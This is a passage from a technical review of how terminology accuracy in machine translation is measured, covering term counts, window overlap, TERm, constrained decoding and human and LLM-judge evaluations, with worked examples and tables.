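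The cap at 1 stops extra occurrences of one term from making up for missing occurrences of another, but extra occurrences can still make up for missing ones of the same term. Acronyms can cause this, as the pronoun did here. If the glossary allows both "real time gross settlement" and "RTGS", a translation that introduces the term as "real time gross settlement (RTGS)" gets two matches for one source occurrence, so it can miss a later one without lowering its score.

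The score can also be too low. A translator who wrote *Überdruckventil* twice and used a pronoun the third time would get 2/3, although nothing is wrong with the text.

### Which terms count

Before counting, someone has to decide which source terms require a particular translation. The easiest way is to search the source text for glossary entries, but a search cannot distinguish between senses of a word. *Findings of the WMT Shared Task on Machine Translation Using Terminologies* (Alam, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I have hay fever though too". A search would match "fever" and make *fièvre* the required term, but the French for hay fever is *rhume des foins*. Haque and colleagues give a similar example from their court judgments, where "right" is a legal term except in phrases like "fracture of right elbow".

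Mistakes of this kind favour systems that insert terms regardless of context. If 5% of the requirements in a test are spurious, a perfect translator scores about 95% and a system that forces in every term scores 100%. A bad glossary entry has the same effect. Scansani and Dugast used a client's glossary without cleaning it, and one entry gave "NEXT" as the translation of *Vor*, a German preposition that usually means "before". Provider 3 applied it and produced a wrong translation, which would count as a success when counting terms.

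When the search misses a term, the term is left out of the denominator, so a wrong translation of it does not lower the score. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues had this problem with shortened official terms. Their program missed the term or recognised only part of it, and a correct translation of the whole term did not always contain the glossary's translation of that part.

Such errors are especially hard to notice when the same software supplies the terms to the translation system and checks the output. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues calculated term accuracy with a component of the system that forced the terms into the output, so the hard methods were certain to score 100% unless they crashed or timed out, even when the terms fitted badly.

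For WMT's 2021 task, professional translators labelled each match according to whether the glossary entry applied and, if it did, whether the reference used the term exactly, used it correctly in another form, used it wrongly or did not use it. They rewrote references that did not follow the glossary, changing about 8% of the sentences in Chinese, 9% in French, 15% in Russian and 26% in Korean. Without these corrections, a system that followed the glossary would often have disagreed with the reference.

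The choice of terms also determines how difficult a test is. The sentences in the 2025 task came from the software company SAP, whose translators had corrected machine translations. The data includes only cases where they had corrected a term, so an earlier system had got every term in the test wrong. For the documents, the language model GPT-4.1 proposed pairs of terms, and two of the researchers reviewed them, mostly to delete names with standard translations, such as "Hong Kong". Both procedures remove easy terms, so a system will probably score higher on a client's ordinary texts than on these tests.

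Chen and Kageura compared systems over eight language pairs and found that neural systems generally translated terms better in sentences, while older statistical systems did better on terms on their own.

### Terms, occurrences and sentences

The sentence algorithm gives each term in each sentence equal weight, while the document algorithm gives each term in each document equal weight, however often it occurs. If a document contains one term 30 times and nine other terms once each, a system that gets only the frequent term right has translated 30 of 39 occurrences correctly, or 77%, but scores 10% under the document algorithm. If it gets only the frequent term wrong, the figures are 23% and 90%. A client who cares about a product name on every page would want the sentence algorithm, while one with a long list of legal terms that each occur once might prefer the document algorithm.

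To estimate the work left, a reviewer needs the share of sentences in which every term is right, and neither number gives it. Output 2 has 75% of its terms, but someone still has to correct the sentence. If a system gets each term right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a sentence with four terms has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of being entirely right, and a page with 20 terms has a 36% chance.

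Errors often occur together, for example when a system ignores the glossary for a whole sentence. Suppose 100 sentences have four required terms each and the system misses 20 of the 400, an accuracy of 95%. A reviewer has 20 sentences to correct if each miss is in a different sentence, but only five if the misses come four to a sentence. Reporting both the term accuracy and the share of sentences with every term right takes no extra checking.

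### How much a perfect score proves

The best systems now get nearly every term right on WMT's sentence test, so only a few misses separate them. Di Rosa reports 99.6% for his system from English into Russian, against 99.0% for a 2025 entry called o3-term-guide. The Russian test has 500 sentences, so with one term in each, those scores mean two misses and five. If the two systems were equally good and missed different terms, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 45% of the time. With two terms in every sentence, the misses would be four and ten, and the probability would still be 18%.

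A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. A system that gets a term wrong 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of passing 300 independent checks without a failure. After 300 checks with no failures, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks, so showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 checks without a failure.

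Alam and colleagues compare two systems using the paired bootstrap. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates both systems' accuracy on that set and repeats the process many times. If one system leads in almost every sample, the difference is probably not due to which sentences happened to be in the test set. The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty of a perfect score, because every sample drawn from 300 successes is also perfect and the estimated uncertainty is therefore zero.

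The 1% figure also holds only if the checks are independent, and in a long document they often aren't. A system that translates "relief valve" correctly on the first page will probably do so on the tenth, so the later occurrences add little information about how it handles other terms.

Statisticians adjust for this by replacing the number of checks, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective checks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

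Here m is the number of occurrences of each term, and ρ measures how far the results for one term agree with each other, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose 300 checks cover 30 terms with 10 occurrences each. If ρ is 0.8, the checks are equivalent to about 37 independent ones, and finding no failures is consistent with failure rates up to nearly 8%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the limit is almost 10%.

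If a test has some failures, the evaluator can account for repeated terms by having the bootstrap resample whole terms, with all their occurrences, instead of single sentences. If it has none, it is safer to base the calculation on the number of different terms than on the number of occurrences. A client with a termbase of several thousand entries will learn more from 300 terms that occur once each than from 30 that occur ten times each.

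## Checking that the term is in the right place

A count of terms doesn't show where they appear in the output, which is why it didn't reveal the mistranslated "relief valve" in the German manual. A system could exploit this by adding every missing term to the end of its output. If it wrote *tos seca* after the last full stop of Output 2, term accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%, although the medical claim would still be wrong. BLEU, worked out by hand as before, would fall only from 58.2 to 57.5. The extra words would be mostly useless, but *seca* would match the reference and the longer output would avoid the brevity penalty.

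### The appended-terms test

ibn Alam and colleagues tried this trick on real translations of the TICO-19 texts. They took the output of existing systems, added the required terms that each sentence lacked, and scored both versions. They also scored two measures of their own, window overlap and 1 − TERm, which are meant to reflect a term's surroundings as well as its presence. These are the results for OPUS-MT, a family of freely available translation models:

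| | Term accuracy | BLEU | Window overlap | 1 − TERm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 82.2% → 100% | 46.24 → 46.40 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 61.1 → 60.7 |
| English–Russian | 71.6% → 100% | 25.47 → 25.62 | 38.8 → 36.4 | 40.5 → 40.0 |
| French–English | 74.8% → 100% | 39.43 → 39.04 | 35.8 → 34.7 | 48.6 → 47.9 |
| Russian–English | 85.5% → 100% | 29.02 → 28.91 | 33.5 → 32.1 | 42.0 → 41.5 |

BLEU rose slightly in two of the four language pairs. Window overlap and 1 − TERm fell in all four, as they should, but the falls are small beside the gains in accuracy. Averaging accuracy and window overlap would therefore reward a system for sticking its terms on the end. For English–French, the average rises from 71.2 to 78.6. The falls are also visible only to someone who has both versions of the output. A developer who saw only a window overlap of 57.2 would have no reason to suspect that the terms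 were misplaced.

An appendix to the paper gives results for a "naive" and a "smart" version of the trick without explaining the labels. The smart figures match the main results, where the researchers added only the missing terms. The naive version probably added every required term, including those already in the sentence. It lowered BLEU and 1 − TERm more than the smart version did, with 1 − TERm for English–French falling to 57.1. Oddly, window overlap was slightly higher for the naive version in all six combinations of system and language pair tested.

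### Window overlap

To calculate window overlap, the evaluator finds each required term that appears in both the output and the reference. In each text, the evaluator takes the nearest *n* content words on either side of the term, skipping punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "and" or "the"). The score is the percentage of these words, not counting the term itself, that the two windows share. Ibn Alam and colleagues use windows of two and three words.

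This definition leaves some choices open. It doesn't mention numbers, for example, and it doesn't specify which window's length to divide by. For the sentence about MERS, suppose that the window is two words, that *98%* counts as a word, that *y*, *como* and *sus* are stopwords, and that the evaluator pools both sides and divides by the number of words in the reference's window. The windows around *tos seca* are then:

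| | Two words before | Two words after | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | fiebre, 98% | 47%, disnea | |
| Output 1 | fiebre, 98% | 47%, disnea | 4 of 4 |
| Output 2, *tos seca* appended | principales, síntomas | none | 0 of 4 |

This is the desired result. But if the evaluator skips numbers, the reference's window becomes *tenían*, *fiebre*, *disnea* and *principales*. The appended term's window then shares *principales* with it by chance, and the term scores 25%.

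How the evaluator scores missing terms matters more. In Output 2 without the appended words, *fiebre* and *síntomas* have perfect windows, and *tos* has three words out of four because *seca* is not beside it. If the evaluator averages only the terms it found, Output 2 scores 92%, and appending *tos seca* lowers this to 69%. If a missing term scores zero, Output 2 already scores 69%, and appending the term does not change the score.

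The published figures don't settle whether the researchers' program scores missing terms as zero or averages only over the terms found. Online-G, which produced only 1.6% of the Khmer terms, had a window overlap of 0.7, which suggests that missing terms score zero. Under that rule, however, appended terms could lower the score only by falling within the windows of terms near the end of a sentence, which seems unlikely to explain the whole three-point fall in French. Averaging over the terms found doesn't fit well either. For the French average to fall only to 57.2, the appended terms would need an overlap of about 44% each, which is hard to believe for words added after the end of a sentence.

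Ibn Alam and colleagues found that systems with high term accuracy also had high window overlap, and took this as an encouraging sign that systems which handle terms well also place them well. But if missing terms score zero for window overlap, some of that agreement comes from how the scores are calculated, since a missing term lowers both.

Scores from different tests aren't comparable either. In WMT's 2021 task, Alam and colleagues report a window overlap of 0.359 for the best English–French system, which produced 97% of the terms. OPUS-MT had scored 60.1 on the earlier test, where it produced 82% of the terms and had a similar BLEU score. Window overlap is therefore useful for comparing systems on one test set with one program, but a single score means little on its own.

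### TERm

The second measure, TERm, is based on Translation Edit Rate (TER). TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and divides by the length of the reference. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a group of words. In TERm, an edit to a reference word counts as 2 instead of 1 if the word belongs to a required term. ibn Alam and colleagues report 1 − TERm, so a higher score is better.

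Turning Output 1 into the reference takes seven edits. Three change *Comparablemente* to *De manera comparable*, two change *realizado en* to *de*, one replaces *mostró* and one deletes *sus*. None involves a required term, so each counts as 1 and the total is 7. The reference has 30 words, so the score is 1 − 7/30, or 76.7%. Output 2 also needs the term word *seca*, which adds 2. In the appended version, moving *seca* back into place also adds 2, and deleting the leftover *tos* adds 1.

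| | Term accuracy | BLEU | Window overlap | 1 − TERm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 100% | 68.1 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Output 1 with *presentaban* for *tenían* | 100% | 58.2 | 94% | 73.3% |
| Output 2 | 75% | 58.2 | 92% or 69% | 70.0% |
| Output 2, *tos seca* appended | 100% | 57.5 | 69% | 66.7% |

TERm does well on this sentence. It ranks the version with the harmless verb change above the one missing *seca*, whereas BLEU scores the two equally, and it ranks the appended version last.

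On whole test sets the extra weight has much less effect. For the unaltered English–French output, ordinary 1 − TER was 61.4 and 1 − TERm was 61.1. Surprisingly, appending the terms lowered 1 − TER more than 1 − TERm in all six combinations (by 0.6 points against 0.4 in French). The likely reason is that the extra weight applies to missing terms as well as misplaced ones. Inserting a missing three-word term word by word adds 6 to the weighted edit total. If the term has been appended, a single shift can move all three words into place, so appending it can reduce the total more under TERm than under TER.

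1 − TERm also closely follows general translation quality. *CUNI systems for WMT21* notes this about Charles University's entry to WMT's 2021 task. A model that received no glossary but had trained on more text scored 0.587 on 1 − TERm and produced 85% of the terms, while a model trained to use supplied terms scored 0.581 and produced 95%. In the English–Russian part of the same task, the system with the best 1 − TERm of the ten had the worst term accuracy, 79%. Alam and colleagues suggest that this may show a conflict between using the terms and translating well. It could equally mean that 1 − TERm mostly measures translation quality.

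Window overlap was more useful to the Charles University team. When their model saw every alternative translation in the glossary for a term, it produced 98% of the terms, up from 86% without a glossary, but window overlap fell from 0.289 to 0.253. When it saw only the first translation, it produced 95% of the terms and window overlap rose to 0.297. The model given every translation had gained more terms at the expense of the text around them. Its BLEU also fell, from 44.0 to 41.7, so in this case BLEU would have shown the problem too.

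### Good translations with low scores, and bad ones with high scores

Both measures need a reference and treat its wording as the standard. In the table above, replacing *tenían* with *presentaban* lowers window overlap by 6 points because the verb is next to *fiebre*. The same change four words earlier would not have lowered it at all. A translator who reorders a sentence to make it read better may put every term next to different words and lose most of the score.

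Languages whose words take many endings make this worse, because window overlap compares the neighbouring words as written. The Finnish for "to like coffee" is *pitää kahvista*, and "to love coffee" is *rakastaa kahvia*. Changing the verb also changes the noun's ending, so one rewording can produce two mismatches in a window. Reducing the neighbours to their lemmas would remove the mismatch in the noun. Results from WMT's 2021 task suggest how much scores can shift between languages. One company's system used 87% of the required terms from Czech into German, with a window overlap of 0.428, and 57% from English into Korean, with an overlap of only 0.067. Korean attaches particles to its nouns, which would make exact matches rarer, though the Korean translations were also weaker in general.

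German compounds cause another problem. Where the Czech had a term for bleeding and a word for muscles, the German reference had the single word *Muskelblutung*, but one system wrote *Blutungen in den Muskeln* ("bleeding in the muscles"). Alam and colleagues observe that the automatic measures favour the separate words, although the compound is often more natural. A program that looks for whole words cannot find *Blutung* inside *Muskelblutung*, so it has no window to compare.

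The opposite error is a term in the right place but in the wrong form. *Coming to Terms with Glossary Enforcement* (Bane, Zaretskaya and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that finds the word a system has used for a source term and replaces it with the glossary's translation. The new word takes the old one's place, so its position is usually right. But when the glossary gave the Russian infinitive for "run", the method translated "I see him run" as roughly "I see how he to run". Window overlap ignores the term's own words, so it can give such a sentence a perfect score, and a lemma count also accepts the infinitive. On the paper's larger English–Russian test, the method had an exact-match rate of 98%, against 69% without a glossary, but the COMET score fell from 0.70 to 0.62.

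### Tying the term to its source

In their appendix, ibn Alam and colleagues describe several other ways to check a term's position. One uses word alignment, in which a program links each source word to the words that translate it. The evaluator then looks for the required term only among the words linked to the source term. This can also find terms whose words are not next to each other. For example, the Charles University system translated a list of "communicable and respiratory diseases" as *maladies transmissibles et respiratoires*, which is good French, but the official program counted the required term as missing because *maladies respiratoires* did not appear as a phrase.

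This check can miss a misplaced term if the aligner links it to the source word. In the appended version of the MERS sentence, "dry" has no translation except the *seca* at the end, so an aligner may well link the two. ibn Alam and colleagues suggest discouraging links between distant positions, but this would cause errors in language pairs with very different word order.

Another variant, the reordering penalty, needs no aligner. If a word is at position *i* in an output of length |h| and at position *j* in a reference of length |r|, its match counts for only:

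1 − | i/|h| − j/|r| |

*Seca* is word 22 of 30 in the reference and word 31 of 31 in the appended version, so it still earns 1 − (1 − 0.73), or 73%, of the credit. The penalty is mild, and a term that belongs near the end of the sentence would lose almost no credit for being appended. Ibn Alam and colleagues also point out that a system could avoid the penalty by scattering its terms through the output in roughly the order of the source.

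A third idea is to take a short phrase around each term in the reference and the matching phrase from the output, and calculate BLEU on these phrases alone. For *tos seca*, with two words or punctuation marks on either side, the evaluator would compare *(98%) , tos seca (47%) y* with Output 2's *(98%) , tos (47%) y*. The score then depends on the term and its immediate context rather than on the wording of the whole sentence. This also needs an alignment, but aligning two Spanish texts accurately should be easier than aligning Spanish with English. Replacing BLEU with chrF would make the comparison more tolerant of differences in word endings. The researchers also tried replacing the neighbouring words with those that a grammar parser connects to the term, such as the verb it is the object of.

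These refinements detected the appended terms no better than window overlap, the simpler measure. From English into French, BLEU on the phrases fell from 53.8 to 52.0 and the parser-based score from 59.1 to 57.0, slightly less than window overlap fell. From French into English, both scores wrongly rose when the terms were appended, while window overlap fell in all six combinations.

Alignment has become more accurate since then. Dahan and colleagues link terms in English scientific texts to their French translations. A program first compares vectors that represent the words of the two sentences and proposes a match. When the similarity is below 0.8, a large language model reads the sentence pair and picks out the translation, or returns nothing if the term is missing. An annotator checked 100 of the links and found 96 correct. Linking the terms requires no human reference. An evaluator who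 used such links on the German manual could see that the third "relief valve" became *Absperrhahn* and mark it wrong, however many times *Überdruckventil* occurs elsewhere.

A sentence can contain the right term and still be wrong. *TermJudge* also starts from linked terms, and uses a large language model to judge whether each unexpected translation is an error. In a test on geoscience articles where the model judged every term, it accepted 398 translations that human annotators had marked as errors. The largest group, 159, were mistakes in the grammar around the term, such as a wrong article, preposition or agreement.

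### When forcing a term damages the sentence

Constrained beam search can produce something close to a translation with its terms appended after the full stop, though no real system does exactly that. Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*. The search has to include the required term but doesn't track which source word it translates, so the model may translate that source word in its own way and also insert the required term somewhere else. Required to use *Budget* in a German translation of "It already has the budget", their system wrote *Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt* ("The budget already has the budget"). It translated a German sentence about a cup being the only chance to win something as "The cup was the only way to get something to win a chance". This output contains both required words, *cup*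 and *chance*, so its term accuracy is 100%.

Hasler and colleagues repaired this with the model's attention weights, which show how much each source word influences the next output word. Their search inserts a term only when the model is attending mainly to the matching source word, then hides that source word so the model can't translate it again. The second sentence became "The cup was the only chance to win something." Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Template-based Method for Constrained Neural Machine Translation*, place terms in a separate step. Their model first writes a template that fixes the order of the required terms and leaves gaps between them, then fills in the gaps.

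To measure duplication, Hasler and colleagues counted sequences of seven characters that occurred more than once in a sentence. On their English–German development set, they found 443 without a dictionary, 610 when the search forced dictionary terms into the output, and 471 when it also used attention. The last two systems scored 26.4 and 26.6 BLEU, a difference unlikely to make anyone look for repeated passages. In another experiment, they forced up to two words from each reference into the output. BLEU rose from 24.9 to 29.2, since the forced words were certain to match, while the output grew from the same length as the reference to 14% longer. Some of the extra length came from whole passages that the system translated twice.

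ibn Alam and colleagues compared free and constrained search in one Russian–English system:

| | Free search | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|
| Term accuracy | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| BLEU | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| Window overlap | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| 1 − TER | 44.4 | 30.5 |
| 1 − TERm | 43.9 | 30.0 |

A developer who only counted terms would conclude that the constraints had made no difference, though the translations had become much worse. It is strange that accuracy did not rise, because the purpose of constrained search is to include the terms. ibn Alam and colleagues do not explain this. The beam may have been too narrow, as in one of Dinu and colleagues' tests, or the forced forms may have differed from the ones the program counted. Either way, something seems to have gone wrong in this setup, so the result is weak evidence against constrained search in general.

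It does show how the measures react to a damaged translation. Window overlap fell by almost 6 points, twice as much as in the appended-terms test for French. 1 − TERm fell by 13.9 points, but so did ordinary 1 − TER, so the extra weight on terms made no difference. That fall is three times as large as BLEU's, which would fit an output full of repeated text, because every surplus word adds an edit. If that is the cause, comparing the length of the output with the length of the reference would have revealed the repetition without windows, alignments or stopword lists.

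## What human evaluators find

Term counts, window overlap and TERm are used in place of the judgement of a reader who knows both languages. A few research teams have asked such readers directly, and their answers help show how far to trust each score.

### Asking about a single term

ibn Alam and colleagues gave experienced bilingual speakers an English sentence, one of its terms, the glossary's translation of that term and a system's output. They asked whether the system had translated the term correctly, and whether the text around the term was correct. The second question catches sentences like *Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt*, which contains the required word and makes no sense.

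Bergmanis and Pinnis had four professional translators, all native speakers of Latvian, identify what kind of mistake a system had made by labelling each term "correct", "wrong lexeme" (the wrong word, whatever its ending), "wrong inflection" or "other". For example, one English phrase was "basic knowledge of periodic maintenance", and the glossary gave *periodiskā apkope* for "periodic maintenance". A system that wrote *par periodiskā apkope* had the right words in the wrong case, because the preposition *par* requires *periodisko apkopi*.

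The translators judged 147 terms in 100 sentences from the car industry. The last column of the table gives the automatic lemma count, which Bergmanis and Pinnis ran on the full test set of 768 sentences.

| System | Correct | Wrong lexeme | Wrong inflection | Other | Lemma count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | 55.1% | 42.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 62.2% |
| Trained on exact forms, as by Dinu and colleagues | 45.2% | 7.9% | 44.9% | 2.0% | 93.4% |
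| Trained on lemmas | 92.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 92.0% |

The lemma count puts the system trained on exact forms slightly ahead, but the translators accepted fewer than half of its terms, a lower share than for the system with no glossary. The count works as intended, since "correct" and "wrong inflection" together make up 90.1% for the exact-form system and 94.3% for the one trained on lemmas, close to the automatic figures. But a Latvian reader sees a grammatical error in nearly half of the exact-form system's terms. The organisers of WMT's 2026 terminology task, which covers Polish and Basque, added a separate measure of whether terms are grammatical in their context.

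A form that differs from the reference isn't always an error, though. Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, examined terms that an automatic check had marked wrong. Sometimes the system had inflected the term correctly within a valid translation that was worded differently from the reference. In other cases the ending fitted the sentence but the sentence itself was wrong.

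Bergmanis and Pinnis also asked translators which of two translations was better overall. The translators preferred the system trained on lemmas for 39% of sentences, preferred the system with no glossary for 3%, and called the rest equal. This casts some doubt on the Latvian results from ibn Alam and colleagues, in which training on lemmas lowered BLEU by 1.7 points. The translators' preferences fit better with the 4.4-point gain, from 30.6 to 35.0, that Bergmanis and Pinnis had reported. ibn Alam and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so the Latvian fall is weaker evidence against BLEU than it first appears.

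### Terminology errors in MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) covers every kind of translation error. Annotators mark each error in a sample of text and give it a type and a severity. A common weighting assigns 25 penalty points to a critical error, 5 to a major one, 1 to a minor one and 0 to a neutral one. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), MQM came out of an EU-funded project in 2014, and its designers meant it for both human and machine translations.

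W3C's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020) lists three terminology errors: a wrong term, inconsistent use of terms, and a term that does not match the termbase. Many evaluations use a shorter list. The annotator guidelines in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) list only inconsistent use and terms that are non-standard or do not fit the context. An annotator who follows them has no reason to mark a standard synonym of the client's term as an error. To check with MQM whether a translation follows a glossary, an evaluator needs the longer list and has to show annotators the glossary.

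Like BLEU, the total MQM score changes little with errors on terms, because such errors are few. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) found in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that inappropriate terms made up 5.1% of the errors in Chinese–English translations. Annotators rated 31% of these as major, compared with 47% of all errors. Inappropriate terms therefore accounted for only 0.22 (about 4%) of the machine systems' average penalty of 5.33.

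*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collected MQM annotations for biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. Terminology made up 10% of the errors, compared with 6% in WMT's general data. But 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, against 45% of the general ones, and faulty segments in both sets had about two errors each. Terminology errors were therefore about equally frequent in both, at roughly six per 100 segments. The biomedical annotators marked 52% of errors as major or critical, against 26% in the general data, where most annotators could not choose "critical".

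Counting only errors labelled "Terminology" can miss most of the errors that affect terms. *TermJudge* linked terms to their translations in part of the same biomedical data and found that MQM errors touched 21.7% of the term translations, but only a fifth of those carried that label. For example, an annotator would probably mark the missing *seca* in *tos seca* as an omission. It is safer to count every error that overlaps a required term, or to ask about each term separately.

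### A small test in 2021

ibn Alam and colleagues used their two questions to test their own measures. The bilingual speakers judged 90 French outputs from two systems and 192 Russian outputs from three. The researchers then compared the automatic scores of outputs with a correctly translated term and outputs with a wrong or missing one.

BLEU and TERm scores did not visibly differ between the two groups in either language. Window overlap, which compares the words around a term with those in the reference, separated them. Most outputs with a wrong or missing term had very low overlap, though a few had high overlap and a few outputs with the correct term had low overlap. ibn Alam and colleagues concluded that an evaluator should combine a sentence-level score with window overlap and term accuracy.

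The sample was small, and the study does not report how often two annotators agreed on the same output. If the program scores missing terms as zero, part of the separation in the window overlap result comes from terms being absent, which a plain count would also have found. The study is good evidence that BLEU and TERm miss wrong terms, but because it does not show term accuracy beside the human answers, it doesn't establish that window overlap adds much to a count.

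### The English–Finnish study

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, with more evaluators and more questions. They sampled 100 English sentences and had five systems translate each into Finnish:

- a baseline translation model
- Gemma 3 12B, a language model with the required terms in its prompt
- a translation model with further training on following supplied terms (the "term-trained" model)
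- the term-trained model with constrained beam search, which forces the terms into the output
- a model that receives a back-translation of the required Finnish term in place of the English term, also with constrained beam search

The second and third are soft methods, and the last two are hard. Some of the sentences came from texts on government and the built environment, paired with real Finnish termbases, and the rest came from a set with invented brand names.

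Of the three evaluators, one had experience as a translator, one was bilingual in English and Finnish, and one had worked in Finnish public administration. Each first did a paid training task of 30 translations, which took about an hour. The researchers then went through the answers with them, cleared up misunderstandings and discarded the training data. They included this step because an annotator on an earlier project had misunderstood the instructions, and nobody noticed until the work was finished.

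All three then rated all 500 translations in shuffled order. They scored fluency and preservation of meaning on sliding scales, and were told not to lower the meaning score for reasonable synonyms. They answered six yes/no questions about each sentence: whether it was too garbled for anyone to judge the terms, whether the terms were correct, and whether any term was missing, still in English, misspelled, or misused so that the meaning suffered. Misuse covered terms in the wrong place or with the wrong ending.

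A large language model, GLM-5, answered the same questions from written instructions. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge.

### How often the evaluators agreed

If two evaluators often disagree about whether a term is correct, a score that disagrees with one of them may not be at fault. The usual statistic for yes/no answers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

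Evaluator 1 marked the terms correct in 293 of the 500 translations and Evaluator 2 in 224. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.59. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree 49% of the time, so this kappa means that the evaluators agreed about 79% of the time.

| Question | Kappa between evaluators | Kappa between LLM judge and evaluators |
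|---|---|---|
| Term left in English | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Term missing | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Terms correct | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Sentence is nonsense | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Term misused | 0.27 to 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Term misspelled | 0.14 to 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.29 |

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare errors. Evaluators 1 and 2 gave the same answer about misspelling for around 94% of the translations, but their kappa was only 0.18, because almost every answer was "no" and they would often have agreed by chance. Evaluator 1 found 10 misspellings and Evaluator 2 found 28, and they can have agreed on only about four.

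Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues used 0.6 as the lowest acceptable kappa, a conventional threshold that they describe as arbitrary. They kept the questions about missing, untranslated and correct terms, although the kappa for "correct" was right at the threshold, and dropped the others. They also kept the two sliding scales, where correlations between evaluators ranged from 0.53 to 0.65.

Some of the disagreement came from the form, which let evaluators tick both "correct" and "misused" for the same sentence. Evaluator 1 did this 37 times, Evaluator 2 did it 28 times, and Evaluator 3 never did. One evaluator said afterwards that fitting errors into the categories took a lot of time. The form had no obvious box for a long term whose first word was right and whose other words were reasonable synonyms, or for a misleading term from the same field.

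Bergmanis and Pinnis got much higher kappas, from 0.87 to 0.98. They used free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, here 25%. This inflates the result when most answers are the same, but the ordinary correction would still give roughly 0.83 to 0.93. Their task was probably easier. The translators labeled one term at a time, and professional translators had made the glossary. The Finnish evaluators had to give one answer for all the terms in a sentence, and some of those terms came from bad matches with a termbase.

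MQM raters don't agree with each other much more than the Finnish evaluators did. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is still well above the agreement that older rating methods produced.

### Which automatic scores followed the evaluators

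Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues gave each translation a human score from 0 to 3, the number of evaluators who had marked its terms correct. They compared this with the automatic scores using Kendall's tau-b, which looks at pairs of translations. A pair is concordant if both scores put the same translation ahead and discordant if they disagree:

τ-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs not tied on the first score × pairs not tied on the second)

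Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.2 would mean that 60% of pairs were in the same order under both scores and 40% were in the opposite order.

| Automatic score | Tau-b with "terms correct" |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.514 |
| COMET | 0.322 |
| Term accuracy | 0.195 |
| chrF2 | 0.177 |
| 1 − TERm | 0.143 |

Term accuracy is designed to measure whether a text uses the required terms, but it did worse than COMET, which has no information about the glossary beyond what the reference contains. It also did not agree well with the evaluators on whether terms were missing, with a kappa of only 0.29 to 0.36.

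The mix of systems partly explains this result. Two of the five forced every term into the output, so their term accuracy was always 100%, even though their translations were often bad. Within those two systems, term accuracy could not separate good sentences from ruined ones. COMET could, because ruined sentences also lose meaning and fluency, and evaluators seldom judge the terms correct in a sentence they can't understand. In a comparison of only soft methods, which encourage terms without forcing them, term accuracy might look better and COMET worse.

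The termbases also contained entries that did not fit. One English sentence concerns restrictions "applying to construction or other action". For "construction", the termbase lists *rakennettu kohde* and *rakennettava kohde*, meaning something already built and something still to be built. The sentence is about the activity of building, so the reference uses *rakentamista*, from the verb "to build". The term count marks *rakentamista* as wrong, while COMET gives credit for it. The researchers expected COMET to accept valid synonyms and to penalise a missing term only when the meaning changed, which for sentences like this one is close to how a person would judge.

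COMET is still not a measure of term use. Its tau of 0.322 is low, and it seems to correlate with the human answers because the better translations among these 500 also tended to use the correct terms.

The LLM judge came closest to the human scores, with a tau of 0.514. This is somewhat better than it looks, because the judge only answers yes or no and the human score has four levels, so even a perfect judge would fall short of 1. If the human scores were spread evenly over the four levels, the highest possible tau would be about 0.82. The judge also never accepted the terms in a translation that all three evaluators had rejected, which suggests using it as one check among several. But it was poor at noticing missing terms, where its kappa with the evaluators was below 0.2, and this is the one thing a simple program does reliably if the glossary is clean.

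### Soft and hard methods in front of readers

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues report totals and differences from which each system's results can be calculated. The table gives the number of translations out of 100 that Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 put in each category.

| System | Terms correct | Term missing | Term left in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39, 39, 39 | 35, 41, 34 | 18, 17, 17 |
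| Gemma 3 (soft) | 82, 59, 65 | 2, 2, 6 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Term-trained (soft) | 72, 65, 68 | 12, 14, 10 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Term-trained, constrained search (hard) | 52, 35, 55 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Back-translation, constrained search (hard) | 48, 26, 42 | 10, 7, 7 | 2, 2, 2 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of the term-trained model, which differ only in the search method. Constrained search reduced the number of translations with a missing term from 10–14 to 1–4, but it also reduced the number with correct terms by 20, 30 and 13, depending on the evaluator, so the output was worse for readers overall.

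Neither hard system had significantly more correct translations than the baseline. The evaluators also found missing terms in 7 to 10 of the back-translation system's outputs, even though constrained search is supposed to force every term in.

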